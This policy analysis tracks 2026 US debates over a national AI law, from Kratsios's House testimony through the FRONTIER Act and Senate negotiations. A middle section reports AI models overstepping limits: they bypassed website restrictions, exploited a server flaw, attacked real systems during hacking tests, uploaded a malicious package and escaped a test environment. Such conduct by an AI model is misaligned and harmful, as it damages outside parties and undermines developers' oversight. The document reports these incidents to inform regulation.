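Sector regulators oversee uses of AI, so none of them is clearly responsible for what happens inside a company that uses AI to build its next model. George Whitesides, the California Democrat who had asked about children, raised this at the January hearing. He asked how Kratsios saw the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. If each generation speeds up work on the next, AI could advance too quickly for people to check it. Whitesides thought it was "probably irresponsible not to have a plan".

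According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios answered that the government should fund researchers who work on the problem. But he said that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" would hurt the AI economy and could do more harm than good. He was speaking generally as a policymaker and did not mention the framework.

### Whether to wait for proof

A sensible argument supports that answer. A rule costs money from the day it takes effect, while its benefit depends on a harm that may never come. Legislators who have never seen the harm also have to guess what causes it. California and New York, for instance, decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, which could be a poor guide to danger. Doing the research first would let Congress write a better rule later.

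Whitesides replied, "We'll see. We'll see," and added that this was important "when we're dealing with the future of the human race". Don Beyer returned to the subject at the end of the hearing. He warned that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow" and said that even the best computer scientists don't know exactly how neural networks work. He then moved on to state laws, so Kratsios did not respond.

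Neither Democrat proposed a particular rule, but both objected to waiting for proof before regulating. With most products, a country can learn from the first accident and regulate afterward. That approach fails if the first serious accident is one the country cannot recover from, or if events move faster than Congress.

Kratsios was also asking for more proof than the regulators he praised do. The FDA asks for evidence that a device is safe before it is sold, rather than waiting for patients to get hurt. He could answer that the FDA knows from long experience how devices injure people, while nobody has that experience with self-improving AI.

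In the research half of his answer, Kratsios named no program or funding amount. He had told Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, that the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI research steady while trimming other budgets, but most AI research is unrelated to this risk. Whitesides spent the rest of his time attacking the administration's cuts to science.

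Kratsios did not mention the middle course of requiring companies to report what they see. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It recommends collecting better evidence, because the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A reporting requirement is still regulation, but it is less of a burden than a limit on development, and it would produce the proof that Kratsios wanted.

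### How hypothetical the risk was by the fall

Kratsios's premise combined two claims: that self-improving AI was hypothetical, and that nobody had demonstrated harm from it. The first has aged worse.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research but did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it published the figures because AI systems were "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves".

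That is a company's estimate about itself, and a share of the work doesn't show how fast the work is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without the next model arriving any sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined speed directly, spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI.

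The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Outsiders also can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors.

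So AI was already speeding up AI development, with people still in charge, which is not in itself a harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A government that waits for proven harm would do nothing at that point, while one with a plan would presumably have steps to take.

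According to the September figures, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company screened each action before it happened. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Many of those may have been harmless, and the count excludes anything the screening missed.

Anthropic's next report, in October, dealt with what its models had actually done on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior:

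- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's web tool.

Some of the sites whose limits Claude bypassed during Anthropic's internal tests belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

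These cases show that a model can get around a restriction without anyone telling it to, but they don't show serious damage or a connection to self-improvement.

The incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July are better evidence of harm. During tests of Claude's hacking skills, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left the models connected to the internet, and they attacked real systems as if they were part of the test. Android Authority reported that one model got into a company's production database. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case that month, in which its models escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

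A defender of Kratsios could point out that Anthropic found only three such incidents in 141,006 test runs, that human error played a part, and that the company came forward without a new law. In a September assessment, Anthropic called the behavior misaligned but narrow and unlikely in ordinary use. But when its researchers edited a transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked them.

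At the hearing, Kratsios proposed holding people accountable when they misuse AI. That remedy fits these incidents badly, because nobody had asked Claude to break into those companies. The public knows about the cases only because the developers chose to disclose them. New York's RAISE Act will require some reporting on the internal use of models, unless Congress overrides it.

If Kratsios meant in January that nobody had shown a catastrophe from self-improving AI, he was right, and that was still true in December. But by then AI was contributing to its own development, and models had done small, documented harm to outsiders while acting in ways their developers did not intend.

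### CAISI and the testing of models

Kratsios was more comfortable talking about testing AI. When Suhas Subramanyam asked what the federal government should do to reduce AI's risks, Kratsios said NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had "a very important role" in developing ways to evaluate models. He said people would trust a medical model, for example, if they knew someone had tested it.

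CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and, in Kratsios's words, reframed it as a body "focused on standards and innovation". He wanted it to stick to NIST's traditional work on measurement and standards. He told Babin that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" that work. IAPP noted that the AI Action Plan had called for removing references to bias and discrimination from NIST's guide to managing AI risk.

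This vision leaves less room for testing the most capable models. Kratsios had complained to Sarah McBride that these models got too much attention compared with smaller, tuned ones. Yet the AI Action Plan, which he helped write, assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models, and Jay Obernolte opened the hearing by praising CAISI's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

His preference for evaluating tuned models makes sense if the aim is to help a hospital choose software, but it does little to address the problem Whitesides raised. Self-improvement would appear first in the newest models inside a few companies, perhaps months before any hospital could buy them, so an evaluator who concentrates on tuned models would be testing the wrong ones.

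McBride had asked about the READ AI Models Act, a bill she introduced with Obernolte. It would have NIST design standard documents describing a model's safety, performance and risks. She compared them to nutrition labels. Kratsios called such ideas "things to look at and think about and work on". He made no commitment, even though the documents would be voluntary for developers and seem close to what he wanted from NIST.

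Obernolte went further and called for Congress to establish CAISI in statute, because two administrations in a row had set up essentially the same body under different names. He said this was unhealthy for an agency whose mission needs continuity. A statute would make it harder for a future president to close CAISI or change its purpose, and Obernolte said his forthcoming Great American AI Act would provide one.

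Obernolte asked Kratsios directly whether Congress should do this. Kratsios called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and talked about standards but, as IAPP noted, did not endorse the idea. He may have wanted to keep the White House free to reorganize CAISI again. Obernolte thanked him and did not press the point.

### One recommendation on frontier models

The March recommendations do not mention CAISI, NIST or recursive self-improvement. Their only item on the risks of frontier models is in section II, which is mostly about protecting communities. There the White House asked Congress to make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do. It said the agencies should also "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" and consult the developers.

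This goes further than Kratsios did in January by planning for "potential concerns", meaning harm that nobody has yet proved. Whitesides had said roughly that a responsible government should have such a plan. It also gives frontier models some of the attention Kratsios thought they already had too much of. By June, the administration was willing to act on a potential harm. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic's most powerful models went offline that month because of a dispute over whether users could bypass their safeguards.

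But the recommendation places no duty on developers. They would not have to test a model, report an accident or tell the government how much of their research AI was doing. "Consultation" works when a company wants to talk, as Anthropic did when it briefed the White House in October, but even an agency with excellent engineers could learn little from a company that refused. The proposal also doesn't make clear whether CAISI would have a role, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not primarily a national security agency.

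Members of Congress later proposed firmer rules for frontier models in bills of their own.

### Electricity

The March document covered some subjects that Kratsios had discussed in January without presenting them as part of the framework, most clearly electricity. At CES he said that companies building data centers should build their own power supply. "You shouldn't be drawing from the larger grid and ultimately raising prices for Americans," he added, according to MeriTalk, which noted that the administration had no public policy requiring them to do so. A week later he told Babin and McBride that the administration wanted to protect ratepayers, and he praised federal energy regulators for letting data centers generate power on site.

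In section II, the White House turned this into a request that Congress "ensure that residential ratepayers do not experience increased electricity costs" because of new data centers. It also asked for faster federal permits so that AI companies could build or buy on-site power.

The pressure on companies in January had become a proposed legal guarantee, but it covered only households, not businesses such as bakeries. The White House did not explain how to tell whether a data center had raised electricity bills or something else had, such as fuel prices or storm repairs. It also did not say who would pay if a company broke its promise.

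The rest of section II is less contentious. It includes a request for more law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target vulnerable people such as seniors, a topic Kratsios had not discussed at the hearing.

### Copyright and digital replicas

Laura Friedman told Kratsios that AI was already having "hugely problematic impacts" on creative workers and owners of intellectual property, but her question was about Grok, and he did not address this point. In his December order, Trump had promised that the framework would respect copyrights, but he did not explain what that meant.

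The answer in Section III mostly favors AI companies. The White House said it believes that training a model on copyrighted material does not break the law. It acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts.

Congress should also consider letting creators bargain with AI companies as a group. Competing publishers who agree on a price normally risk an antitrust lawsuit, so they would need an exemption. But the White House did not want the legislation to address when AI companies need a license. If courts decide that these companies may train on books for free, authors who bargain together will have much less to sell.

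Section III recommends that Congress consider protecting people against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of AI-generated "digital replicas" of their voice or face, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. This protection would be much broader than the Take It Down Act, which covers only intimate images. For instance, a singer could object to an advertisement that uses a clone of their voice.

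### Government pressure on AI speech

In section IV, the White House asked Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor an AI platform or dictate the information it provides.

Valerie Foushee asked for the administration's legal basis for determining which AI outputs are truthful. Kratsios referred this question, among others, to a procurement memo. The March recommendations don't give a legal basis either, and they don't contain the word "truthful". They deal with limits on federal officials, while Foushee asked about the standard those officials would apply to the states.

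The memo could become a test of section IV. Kratsios told Friedman that agencies buying large language models had to follow the government's new procurement policy. If a company changed its model for all users in order to keep a federal contract, critics could reasonably call the policy pressure to alter content, although a customer can usually choose what to buy and a developer can decline the contract. The White House did not say whether procurement would count as coercion.

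A definition of truth would be hard to write. Friedman had just read out posts in which Grok praised Hitler and called antisemitic claims "unflinching truth".

### Training workers

Kratsios talked about education and jobs at greater length than about the framework. He told members that the Labor Department had awarded about $100 million for AI skills training and that Trump wanted to expand apprenticeships to more than a million a year. When Nick Begich asked whether AI might replace the purpose of work, Kratsios said that AI empowers workers and lets them do "higher-thinking tasks".

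Section VI covers many of the same topics, though he did not present any of this as material for the new law. The White House asked Congress to add AI training to existing education, job-training and apprenticeship programs by "non-regulatory methods". Land-grant universities, the public institutions Congress originally endowed with federal land, would get more capacity to offer technical help and youth programs.

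Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, had asked how schools would pay for this sort of work without it becoming an "unfunded mandate". In response, Kratsios cited the apprenticeship order. Section VI does not specify any funding either, and it places no obligation on employers who replace workers with AI.

The White House also wanted more federal research on how AI changes the individual tasks within a job. Bonamici had asked Kratsios what the Labor Department's planned AI workforce research hub would measure and when Congress would see results, and he said he was not familiar with it.

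## What became of the framework in Congress

By early December 2026, more than eight months after the White House sent its recommendations, Congress had not passed a national AI law. Members of both parties had written proposals, and several of the proposals would require more of the largest AI developers than Kratsios had suggested in January.

### Four pages and 27 requests

The White House published the recommendations on March 20, 65 days after Kratsios testified. They are four pages long and contain 27 requests, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Nearly all are phrased as things "Congress should" do. The White House supplied no statutory text, penalties or deadlines.

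The list was more specific than the AI Action Plan. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the administration's earlier AI documents laid out strategy, while the framework explicitly asked Congress to legislate. Congress still had to define "undue burden" in a bill.

When Kratsios promoted the plan the following week, on March 24, he said its priorities included protecting children, keeping utility bills down and safeguarding intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026). He also repeated a theme from his written testimony, saying that innovators needed certainty and that it was "something that only Congress can provide".

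He described the limits on preemption much as he had in January. Nextgov/FCW's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026) reports that he argued states could still regulate matters such as child safety and their own purchases of AI. This position was closer to Trump's December order than to the March text, which clearly protected only "generally applicable" child-safety laws.

At CES, Kratsios had promised only to deliver a proposal in 2026, but by March 25 the White House wanted Congress to pass the law by the end of the year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Sets Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027*. "We have a big challenge ahead of us," Kratsios said that week, though he was confident of a deal before the next Congress, according to *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026), posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

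### First reactions

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) predicted on the day of publication that the framework would run into the two disputes that had stalled Congress for years, over how to protect children online and whether to preempt state laws. One person quoted in PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* saw the framework as an attempt "to build a larger tent". Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies and would leave the industry as "the Wild West".

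Republicans had doubts too. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, said many of his members were concerned about overpowering the states, according to Politico's *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress*. Earlier in March, he had suggested that a deal might include the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which could attract Democrats. Ted Cruz, who was working with Thune and the White House on a bill, hoped to have something by the end of April, but he and Thune had still not released a text by mid-September.

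Marsha Blackburn mattered because she had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025 and could do so again. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* noted that she had also introduced her own sweeping AI legislation.

New York, Colorado and Illinois moved ahead with AI laws that spring. On June 2, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal one (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This would give companies the single standard Kratsios wanted but, unlike the White House's plan, keep much of what the states had required.

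### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which he had promised at the January hearing. His main partner was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two of the other four members behind it, Scott Franklin and Suhas Subramanyam, had also questioned Kratsios in January.

The 269-page draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate how people use and deploy those models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data and part of another California law, on watermarks, while the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish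 between federalizing a law and preempting it.

In return, Congress would impose duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure California and New York use. Each would have to publish a plan covering:

- whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage;
- how the company protects any model weights it has not made public, meaning the learned numbers that make a model work;
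- how it responds to serious safety incidents;
- how it manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The last item on the list resembles what George Whitesides asked Kratsios about in January, when Kratsios warned against regulating hypothetical harms.

The draft only partly fits Kratsios's argument about start-ups. It would spare small companies the heaviest duties, but the state laws it would displace mostly spare them already. Colorado's rules on hiring software, which fit his argument much better, would probably survive because they mainly concern how companies use AI.

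American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the case for the draft, which is that consistent national rules would help innovation and states would keep most of their authority over AI products. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that Congress would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. ARI had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk, but told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

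The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considered the draft the best federal proposal so far for governing frontier AI, but advised against passing it. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

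### The June bargain

Axios reported that the White House was meanwhile negotiating a different deal with key senators, which would pair three years of preemption with KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). KOSA concerns children's safety on online platforms, and the NO FAKES Act concerns unauthorized digital replicas of people. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

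Kratsios had said at CES that he wanted a framework that was "pro-innovation" and looked out for children. Politically, each goal could win votes for the other. The March recommendations had already asked for age checks and suggested protection against digital replicas, so the White House was offering senators provisions it had said it could accept.

The offer did less to honor the promise Kratsios made at the hearing, because a new federal child-safety law does not keep a stricter state law in force. According to Stan, Axios described the package as blocking "state AI regulation" for three years, which leaves unclear whether a law such as California's SB 243 on companion chatbots would survive. Adding child-safety bills might have won the package supporters, but it also drew new opposition from free-speech groups.

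Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety. That suggests the two subjects were hard to advance at the same time.

### The FRONTIER Act

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees. The bill's short name, the FRONTIER Act, stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

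The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
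| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense because an AI company can build a powerful model before it sells much. A developer that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would count as large. Under the June draft, its revenue would have been far too low for it to qualify.

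An outside auditor checks whether a company kept to its own plan, which might be weak. The verifier has to judge whether the plan and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

A government power to stop a model would be the sharpest break with what Kratsios said in January. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would work like this:

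1. The commerce secretary decides, on a preliminary basis, that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides there is no time.
3. The secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for at most 45 days.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
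5. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only with a new finding.

A company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

Kratsios had opposed regulating harms that nobody had demonstrated. This bill would let the government act before a catastrophe, although the secretary would need evidence about a particular model. It would also regulate frontier models regardless of their use, whereas Kratsios preferred to leave regulation to each sector's agencies. Its new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules, which seems to conflict with the White House's request for no "new federal rulemaking body". Obernolte could reply that the official would work inside an existing department.

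### What the bill would do to state laws

The FRONTIER Act is much closer to what Kratsios said states should keep. It would preempt state duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It expressly protects laws on a state's own use of AI, and laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by AI. That wording resolves the doubt over SB 243 in California's favor. The bill would not affect state rules on data centers, which fall outside the three areas.

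Applied to laws discussed at the January hearing and afterward, the proposals give quite different results:

| State law | March 2026 recommendations | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, frontier safety | Probably barred | Barred for three years | Barred with no end date |
| California, training-data summaries | Probably barred | Barred for three years | Probably kept |
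| Colorado, software in hiring | Depends on what is "undue" | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| California, companion chatbots | Unclear | Probably kept | Kept |

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", borrowing the word "patchwork" from the administration. But the bill would still allow a patchwork of state laws like Colorado's.

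Americans for Responsible Innovation said the sponsors had fixed some of the problems in the June draft but not the main one, which was that preemption would begin at once while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Even the simpler duties would take time, since the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for the safety plans and large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans. If California had to stop enforcing SB 53 on the day the bill became law, its largest developers could go a year with no legal duty to have a plan.

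ARI also worried that courts might read the preemption clause too broadly, and the text gives some reason for concern. The clause defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns a model, and its provision on incident reports refers to "an AI model", not only a frontier model. The federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers, so a state might be unable to demand reports from a company that has no such duty.

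The computing threshold could widen that gap. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that its 2025 law is not new. The summary from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which weakens that argument, but a court need not follow a summary.

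### The Senate draft

Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters reported its terms on September 11, citing two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks. According to Stan's (2026) account of that report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the senators wanted to impose a "duty of care" on the most advanced developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

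A duty of care is stricter than a duty to publish a safety plan, because a company could write an honest plan, follow it and still breach the duty of care if the plan was careless. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

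The draft would override state AI laws, as Kratsios wanted. Its text had not been published, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws it would override or whether it included his exceptions for child safety and data centers. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the preemption were limited to those risks, it might resemble the FRONTIER Act's.

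Thune and Cruz's involvement is strong evidence that opinion had moved. Cruz had led the push for the 2025 moratorium, which would have restrained the states without setting federal safety rules. He was now negotiating a bill that could stop a model's release.

But the negotiators were short of votes and time. Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote soon, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. The bills it covered included one from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a testing program at the Energy Department and one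 from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran requiring a "kill switch".

### Trump turns against "guardrails"

Trump himself had become an obstacle. In mid-September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

That last claim is close to Kratsios's view that existing agencies should regulate AI. But Kratsios drew a different conclusion in March, when he said only Congress could give innovators certainty. Trump's posts also fit poorly with his White House's recommendations, which asked Congress to require safety features for children. House Speaker Mike Johnson sided with Trump, telling reporters that AI companies could "self-regulate".

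In practice, the administration was less dismissive of the risks of frontier models than Trump was in his posts. In early June, Roll Call reported, Trump had signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers can decline these reviews, so the order was much weaker than the Senate draft, but it addressed risks that Kratsios had been reluctant to regulate in January.

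Kratsios's influence on these decisions is hard to judge. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was the administration's "undisputed AI wrangler", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In September Trump called for an "AI Force" to fight "doomers", which set off a scramble for the post of AI czar (Curi 2026, *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*). The job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

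Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on October 3, the report would be due around the end of January 2027. In March, Kratsios and Sacks had already given Congress the administration's recommendations on the federal role. The new review gives members a reason to wait, though it does not withdraw those recommendations.

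### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, though it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result does not clearly show what voters think of preemption.

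Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the time the new members take office, and their sponsors have to start again. Supporters of preemption could still try to add it to a must-pass bill, as Scalise tried to do with the defense bill in 2025. They would need votes from Senate Democrats, who could get better terms by waiting a few weeks.

In the new Congress, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee, and her conditions suggest that preemption would have to come with strong federal rules. The FRONTIER Act includes some of what she wants, such as independent assessment of the largest developers. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. But some Democrats dislike the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, and Trump could veto a bill with the safety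 rules they want.

State laws remain in force in the meantime. New laws in New York and Colorado are due to take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.
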